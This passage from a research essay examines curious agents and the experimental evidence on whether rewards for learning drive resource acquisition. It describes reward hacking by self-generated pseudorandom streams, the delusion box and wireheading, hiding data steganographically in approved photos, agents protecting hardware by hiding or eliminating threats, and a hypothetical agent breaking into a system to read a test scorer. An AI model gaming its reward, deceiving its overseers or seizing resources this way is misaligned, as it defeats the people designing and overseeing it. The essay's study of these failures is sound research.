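| Bits saved, no penalty for losses | 594 | 0 | 594 |
| Fall in average error, from 0.40 to 0.25 | 2.25 | −2.25 | 2.25 |
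| Fall in entropy | 0.92 | −0.92 | 0.92 |
| Divergence, for any change in beliefs | 0.92 | 2.33 | 0.92 |

In the last row, the agent is rewarded for every change in its beliefs. Divergence is never negative, so forgetting is rewarded too, and it earns more than learning does. Designers normally count only changes that follow from an observation. This removes the reward for forgetting but still lets the agent earn 0.92 bits each time it relearns, much like the agent in an earlier section that kept moving between two rooms it couldn't remember at once.

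A designer could close the gap in the compression formula by comparing each new compressor with the best of all earlier ones, tested on the whole history. The agent would then have to keep its old compressors and rerun them. Schmidhuber lists the computation needed to test compressors on the entire history as a problem to solve. This comparison also wouldn't stop the encryption device, because no earlier compressor contained the new key.

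### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau consider an agent that can choose its own observations. A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world. It runs any program the agent gives it and passes the result to the agent as its next observation. At first, the box passes on everything from the world unchanged.

An agent rewarded through its observations will set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 forever. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will do this by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent rewarded for correct predictions will set the box to show a predictable sequence, and will then no longer observe the world.

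A knowledge-seeking agent behaves differently. Ring and Orseau define its goal as ruling out possible environments with as much total prior weight as it can. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely environments, and 256 of them contain a box. The agent tells the box to show a pattern that none of the other 768 would have produced. When the pattern appears, the agent learns that the box is real and gains 2 bits. But all 256 remaining environments would show whatever the agent asks for next, so further patterns can't rule any of them out. To gain the other 8 bits, the agent has to let the world's real output through.

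Ring and Orseau argue this informally. Their argument is about a version of the agent that already knows how the true environment will respond, and they expect the learning version to end up acting the same way. Both versions have unlimited compute. An agent with limited compute may be unable to predict the output of a program it wrote itself, so it could learn something from running it.

The argument also concerns observations the agent has chosen, but the agent could instead arrange to be surprised. For example, it could have a machine toss a million coins under a cover and then lift the cover. If the agent's hypotheses treat each result as a fixed but unknown fact, like the color of a stone on the beach in an earlier section, it gains a million bits and can repeat the tosses to gain more. If they treat the results as chance, the agent earns nothing once it knows the coins are fair.

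### What such an agent would acquire

An agent rewarded for compression progress has little use for telescopes or longer arms if it has an encryption device. If the device produces a gigabyte per second, the agent earns about 8 billion bits of reward per second, even in a sealed room. A telescope would have to supply new regularities at the same rate to earn the agent as much. Lewandowski and colleagues' agent, which observed only its own actions, also needed no outside world.

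The agent does have a use for storage if it keeps its raw history. Schmidhuber estimates that half the capacity of a human brain could hold a lifetime of sensory input at $10^5$ bits per second. A lifetime of input at that rate is about $3\times10^{14}$ bits, and the device would fill that much storage in a little over ten hours. If the agent keeps only the compressed history, each finished gigabyte shrinks to a 256-bit key, so one gigabyte of memory can hold the keys to 31 million finished gigabytes. Storage then matters much less, and the agent's reward depends on how fast it can generate and process the streams.

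The agent's need for speed has no obvious limit. In the investment model of the previous section, an endless supply of things to learn could keep an agent doubling its capacity indefinitely. The outside world may not offer such a supply, but the device does, since it can always pick another key. An agent whose reward is entirely self-made could therefore still have a reason to acquire processors and electricity. It would have to get these from outside, so it would again need sensors and reach, this time to obtain hardware.

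It would also need to protect the hardware. In a second version of Ring and Orseau's model, the environment can rewrite the agent's program. The agents that rely on the delusion box then behave much like agents whose only goal is to survive. Ring and Orseau suggest that a goal-seeking agent might look for a safe place to use the box, and could make that place safe by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to survive, but survival alone earns it no reward, so it must keep investigating the world.

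An agent rewarded for information gain gets no extra reward from a longer stream under the same key. But if it counts coin tosses as facts to learn, it too can benefit from a faster machine and quicker sensors to read the results.

### Repairs

Looks proposes weighting the data so that an agent earns reward for compressing books or pictures of faces but not pseudorandom strings. He calls this less elegant but perhaps more practical. The designer has to decide in advance what is worth learning, which removes much of the appeal of a general reward for curiosity. An agent could also hide its streams in approved material. A 12-megapixel photograph can hold 36 million bits in the least significant bits of its three color channels, so 223 pictures of faces could carry the whole gigabyte.

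Another option is to reward increases in structure, measured by epiplexity, instead of bits saved. The agent would then earn about 10,256 bits for the first key, mostly for the decryption program, and 256 for each later key, whatever the length of the stream. But this reward would penalize some real discoveries. In the earlier cellular automaton example, the agent would lose 4,700 bits of reward for replacing a 5,000-bit catalog of patterns with the 300-bit rule behind them.

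Schmidhuber's 1997 system limits the total reward in a different way. Two modules propose computations and bet on the results, and the winner gains the reward that the loser loses. The pair therefore can't increase its total reward by generating longer streams. A module that had a secret key could still win bets about a stream generated from it, at least until its opponent learned to refuse them.

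*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal to calculate an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of directly from its observations. For a curious agent, this could mean a reward for learning about the stars that self-made data would not increase. It warns that the agent's model must be accurate, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. A curious agent starts with a poor model, so it may not yet be able to tell which of its observations are really about the stars.

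## What curious agents have done in experiments

In experiments, curious agents have wandered at random once they had nothing left to learn. They have also stayed alive without any reward for survival, and picked up simple materials more often than agents acting at random. Most of these results date from before 2025, which makes them old for machine learning research. The agents were small and ran in games or simple simulations, and the researchers decided what the agents could sense and how much compute they had.

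### A maze with nothing left to learn

*AIXIjs* provides the clearest case of a learning reward running out. Its knowledge-seeking agents explored a ten-by-ten grid maze in which one tile held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time. The agents did not value this reward, but seeing it showed them where the dispenser was. Each agent had 200 steps and planned six steps ahead, and the results are averages over 50 runs.

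In one version, the agent knew the layout and that exactly one tile held the dispenser, so it had at most $\log_2 100\approx 6.6$ bits to learn. Once it found the dispenser, every action had an expected information gain of zero, and the agent wandered because the program broke ties at random. It visited 77% of the maze on average, but this varied widely between runs because some agents found the dispenser early by luck.

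In the other version, the agent believed that each tile could be empty, a wall, a trap or a dispenser, independently of the other tiles. Finding the dispenser therefore gave the agent no information about the rest of the maze, and it explored 99% of the maze. The maze and the reward formula were the same in both versions, so the difference came entirely from the agent's initial beliefs, as the entropy bound would suggest.

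The second agent's reward had not quite reached zero even after a full tour, and the agent was still exploring at step 200. After $n$ visits to an empty tile, its confidence that the tile was empty was $(n+1)/(n+2)$, which is 90% after 8 visits and 99% after 98.

An agent doesn't necessarily stop acting when its reward runs out. The first agent kept moving, which was harmless in a maze. But the maze contained nothing to acquire, so the experiment can't show whether an agent in this state would keep, use or give up resources it had gathered earlier.

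### Why curious agents avoided dying

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), the largest early test of curiosity on its own, Burda, Edwards and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. The agents' only reward was a novelty reward, the error in their predictions of what they would see next.

Game programs normally signal when a life or a game has ended, and an agent can use that signal to learn to survive. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step alive is enough to produce a high score. Burda and colleagues removed the signal, so dying became just another event, which returned the agent to the start of the game.

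The agents avoided dying anyway, because they had seen the start of the game many times and could predict it well, so going back there earned them little reward. In Breakout, for example, the wall of bricks becomes more irregular as the player breaks it up, and losing the last life brings back the familiar complete wall. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies grew long enough to break the game's software.

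Survival was an instrumental goal for these agents only because dying led somewhere predictable, which earned them little reward. By the same reasoning, an agent would seek death if it led somewhere less predictable than where it was. Permanent destruction is different because it ends all further reward. None of the games included it, so we can't tell from them how hard a curious agent would work to prevent it.

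Avoiding death and breaking bricks also score points, which helps explain why agents with one version of the reward outscored random play in 75% of the Atari games. In a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, curious agents did worse than random ones. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits many games because designers build them to keep showing players something new. Curious agents might do less well in a world that nobody designed for players.

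In Super Mario Bros., using more compute to train on 2,048 parallel copies of the game instead of 128 produced an agent that explored much more and discovered 11 levels. The researchers supplied the extra copies, and the agent had no way to request them.

### What noise did to them

Burda and colleagues also built the noisy television, in a maze of nine rooms with a reward in the last one. Without the television, agents with a curiosity reward usually learned to reach the last room every time, while agents without one never found it. The researchers then added a television and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the reward consistently after long training. These agents also had a task reward, so the experiment measured how much noise distracted them from a task. It did not test how noise would affect an agent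 with only a curiosity reward.

One of the two versions of curiosity in this test was supposed to resist noise because it predicted only features that helped identify the agent's own actions. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that the remote control defeats this protection by making the noise depend on the agent's actions.

*Beyond Surprise* (2023) tried another remedy, a memory that reduces the reward for kinds of surprise the agent has met before. Its agents carried the television and could watch it at any time. The memory made them watch less, but the television still produced their highest rewards. Only the agent with the memory did better at the task than an agent without curiosity, and the improvement was moderate.

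The same problem appeared with idealized agents in the *AIXIjs* maze. When the maze had a source of random observations next to the starting point, the entropy-seeking agents stayed and watched it, but the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored normally.

When the dispenser was the only random thing in the maze, entropy-seekers that found it stayed beside it indefinitely. On average, they collected more payouts than an agent whose goal was to collect them, a result that *AIXIjs* does not explain. An observer who saw only the payouts would have wrongly concluded that the entropy-seekers wanted them, and it is easy to make the same mistake about any agent that gathers resources.

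### Choosing goals by learning progress

Recent work often uses learning progress to decide what an agent should practice. *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta et al., 2025) trained a small, 248-million-parameter language model to act in Little-Zoo, a text-only world. Its goals ranged from picking up an object to raising a lion. To raise the lion, the agent has to fetch water, use it to grow a plant, feed the plant to a young herbivore and feed the grown herbivore to the young lion. The whole sequence takes 10 to 15 actions.

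The agent received a reward of 1 for achieving a goal, so it was not rewarded for learning alone. Learning progress determined which goals it attempted. If its estimated chance of success at a goal rose from 20% to 50%, its learning progress on that goal was 0.3, and it chose that goal more often than one with progress of 0.1. Progress was zero for goals it always achieved and goals it never achieved. A fall in the success rate counted as much as a rise, so the agent returned to skills it was losing.

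In a set of 25,000 goals, 80% were useless for learning because they were impossible, for instance because the scene contained no water, and only about 0.8% involved raising animals. After 500,000 attempts, Gaven and colleagues' agent succeeded at least 90% of the time in every category of possible goal. An agent that tracked its progress on each goal separately never mastered raising carnivores. Gaven and colleagues' agent did better because it used its language model to estimate progress on goals similar to those it had tried.

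The agent's measured progress could still fall to zero while it had more to learn. After 50,000 attempts in one training run, it had mastered picking things up and growing plants but had not learned to raise any animal, and it measured no progress on any goal. It estimated progress by comparing its present success with its past success. Because it had never succeeded with animals, those goals looked no more promising than the impossible ones.

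Practicing random goals got such an agent making progress again. Even late in training, the agent chose at least 20% of its goals at random, and about one in 125 of those random choices was an animal it could raise. Its learning had saturated locally, although there was still plenty to learn. In this case the agent didn't look for better tools or new territory as its reward faded, because it had no forecast of what they would bring.

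Once progress resumed, the agent moved from picking things up to growing plants and then animals, fetching more materials for each new kind of goal. This is some evidence that learning progress can lead an agent to gather more materials as simpler activities run out. But Gaven and colleagues built the world so that harder goals needed more materials, and the agent learned to fetch them from a reward for success. It could carry only two things at once and started every attempt with nothing, so it could never build up a stock.

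Keeping track of learning progress can itself take a lot of compute. With the settings Gaven and colleagues list, testing each of the 25,000 goals directly would have taken about 51 million test episodes for every 1,000 training episodes. Their learned estimator needed no extra test episodes.

### Wood, stone and coal in Crafter

Hafner (2021), in *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities*, compared agents with and without a task reward in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which players collect materials and build things from them. The player must eat, drink, sleep and survive monsters. To mine stone, the player needs a pickaxe, which requires building a table from wood and then using more wood. Iron tools and diamonds come several steps later.

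Hafner trained two curious agents for a million steps each, without any task reward. One used a novelty reward, and the other, Plan2Explore, planned actions that it expected to yield the most information. The table gives the percentage of games in which each kind of player unlocked each achievement at least once. The task-rewarded agent in the table is DreamerV2, the best of the three task-rewarded agents that Hafner tested.

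| Achievement | Random | Novelty | Information gain | Task reward | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drink water | 9.3 | 52.1 | 48.7 | 80.0 | 92 |
| Collect a sapling | 50.2 | 34.1 | 25.5 | 86.6 | 67 |
| Collect wood | 24.4 | 49.6 | 46.8 | 92.7 | 100 |
| Place a table | 4.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 | 85.7 | 100 |
| Make a wooden pickaxe | 0.3 | 2.5 | 3.3 | 59.6 | 100 |
| Make a wooden sword | 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 40.2 | 45 |
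| Collect stone | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 42.7 | 100 |
| Collect coal | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 14.7 | 86 |
| Collect iron | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 53 |

The curious agents collected wood about twice as often as the random agent and made pickaxes about ten times as often. They were also more likely to continue from one step to the next. In games where they had wood, they placed a table about 35% of the time, compared with 18% for the random agent. In games where Plan2Explore had a table, it made a pickaxe 20% of the time, compared with 7% for the random agent. Hafner considers it encouraging that curiosity alone led to meaningful behavior.

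Still, the curious agents were much closer to the random agent than to the task-rewarded one. Even when Plan2Explore had a pickaxe, it collected stone only about 15% of the time, while DreamerV2 did so 72% of the time. The comparison favors DreamerV2, because its task reward gave 1 point for each achievement the first time it happened in a game, including gathering materials. The curious agents collected wood without any task reward for it.

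The figures also give a rough indication of why the curious agents gathered materials. A pickaxe gives access to stone, coal and everything that comes after them, while a sword helps in fights but gives access to no new material. An agent that made tools to discover more should therefore make more pickaxes than swords. DreamerV2 and the human experts did, but the two curious agents made both equally often. This looks more like interest in a new item, or in the effect of a new action, than preparation for later learning.

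This is weak evidence, because both tools were rare and a sword can help an agent live longer. Plan2Explore may also have planned too poorly to predict how a pickaxe could be used, in which case a better planner would have made more pickaxes.

The curious agents collected saplings less often than the random agent did, which is evidence against a general drive to acquire things. A sapling is one of the easiest things to get in the game, so perhaps the agents soon had nothing more to learn from collecting it. Hafner warns that curious agents may stop doing an activity after a few repetitions, which is why his score covers all of training, not only the end.

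Crafter records whether an agent obtained something, not how much it kept, so an agent that picks up one piece of wood gets the same mark as one that hoards as much as possible. Agents also start each game in a new world with no possessions, so they can't accumulate anything from one game to the next.

DreamerV2, an agent trained on task rewards, made the most elaborate use of resources. After 50 times as much training, it dug shelters, built bridges and sometimes kept plantations of saplings, which it defended against monsters.

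### Sixty-three items in Minecraft

In *Voyager* (2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues built an agent for Minecraft itself that gathered far more. Voyager used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to propose tasks, write programs to carry them out and check the results. It stored each successful program in a library and could build new programs from old ones.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the other language-model agents that Wang and colleagues tested. It made wooden tools after 6 rounds on average, stone tools after 11 and iron tools after 21, and it made a diamond tool in one of three runs, after 102 rounds. AutoGPT, the best of the other agents, needed 92 rounds to make wooden tools and never made a diamond one.

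Voyager had no reward for learning, and GPT-4 did not change as it played. GPT-4 was instructed to discover "as many diverse things as possible", which Wang and colleagues compare to a search for novelty. New items counted toward this goal, so collecting them was part of it. Voyager also gathered resources for later use. GPT-4 was instructed not to propose tasks for which the agent lacked the resources or skills, and it already knew a great deal about Minecraft. It could propose mining iron to make better tools, without the agent having to discover through curiosity that iron was useful.

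The programs Voyager wrote were also useful in other worlds. Wang and colleagues emptied its inventory, moved it to a new world and set it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. With its library of programs, Voyager completed all four in every attempt, after 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without the library, it needed 26 to 36 rounds and failed one attempt at a diamond pickaxe. The stored programs were therefore a resource Voyager could still use after losing all its material ones. But the designers had built the library in, so Voyager never had to give anything up to get more memory.

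### Are language-model agents curious at all?

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue that current language-model agents are not curious in this tradition's sense. These agents can interact with a world and collect observations, but the function that turns text into predictions stays fixed as they do so. More varied sampling or a wider search changes the model's outputs without changing what it has learned about its surroundings.

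They set four conditions for a curious agent. It must predict how its environment will respond to its actions and improve those predictions from what it observes during the task. It must also choose actions partly by how much it expects them to improve its predictions, and retain the improvement after the observations have left the model's context window. An open-ended curious agent must also decide for itself what to investigate.

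Amayuelas and colleagues call it stochastic exploration when a language-model agent studying a new material thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in an arbitrary order. A curious agent would predict the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, run the most informative experiment, and use the result to choose the next. When the relevant computation is hidden inside a network, the researchers conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, not that every language model lacks this ability internally.

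Voyager doesn't meet these conditions. It keeps useful programs, but it isn't designed to choose tasks by how much they would improve its predictions. Gaven and colleagues' agent comes closer. It learns to predict its own success and uses changes in those predictions to choose goals, but the reward for each attempt is still for success. The definition is about how an agent works, so a long list of collected items can't show that an agent is curious.

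The same caution applies outside games. If an agent broke into a computer system to learn how a test's scorer works, and did so only to get a better score, its behavior would be poor evidence of what a reward for learning would do.

### The test that is missing

Newer experiments compare more kinds of curiosity but do not compare their effects on resource acquisition. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 20 intrinsic rewards and no external reward in a detailed simulation of a fruit fly's body. The rewards included versions of information gain, learning progress and empowerment. In arenas with obstacles and sources of smell, each agent chose ten times a second among seven behaviors, such as walking forward, turning left or grooming.

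The researchers then compared the agents with recordings of real flies, in which activity in one brain region weakly predicts a turn about 8 to 15 seconds ahead. The agents that matched best were rewarded for developing varied behaviors that an observer could tell apart. This reward is more closely related to empowerment than to learning progress. The simulated flies couldn't improve their eyes or enlarge their networks. The researchers stopped all learning before the final tests, so those tests couldn't show whether any of the rewards would have faded.

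In *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, Belikov (2026) proposes putting agents with intrinsic rewards in an environment with limited resources. He is concerned that such agents settle into unproductive habits that still satisfy the reward. An agent rewarded for empowerment, for instance, could stay in a small area where it can easily reach many states. Scarcity would make some of these habits impossible to sustain. The experiment is one of three directions in a research agenda, and Belikov reports no results from it.

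Even a successful version would only partly answer the question about resources, because an agent that needs energy to keep going will gather it under almost any reward, if it can learn to. To find out whether a reward for learning adds to this tendency, researchers would have to compare it with other rewards in the same environment and measure which agents gather more than they need.

A direct test would let an agent spend resources on better sensors, more memory or more compute while rewarding it only for learning. None of these experiments does this, though others may have. The closest are the interactivity experiment and the work on cellular automata, where larger networks or more compute often increased how much a learner could gain. But in both cases the researchers chose the size of the network, so the results show that compute can be useful to a learner, not that a learner would spend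 resources to get it.

A small test could place an agent in a room with 50 hidden yes-or-no facts, which it can read one per step. The agent could also take 10 steps to get a lens that lets it read two per step. As with the 100-step detour in an earlier section, getting the lens is worthwhile only if enough remains to learn, in this case more than 20 facts.

A second lens could look just as unfamiliar but have no effect, and the agent could have this information in advance. An agent attracted by new items would seek both lenses, while one that gathers items to help it learn later would seek only the working lens and would stop seeking it as the facts ran out. The researchers could then add new rooms and test whether the agent sought the working lens again.

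The agent would also have to plan more than 20 steps ahead. The agents in *AIXIjs* planned only six steps ahead, so they would have left the lens alone no matter how much there was to learn.
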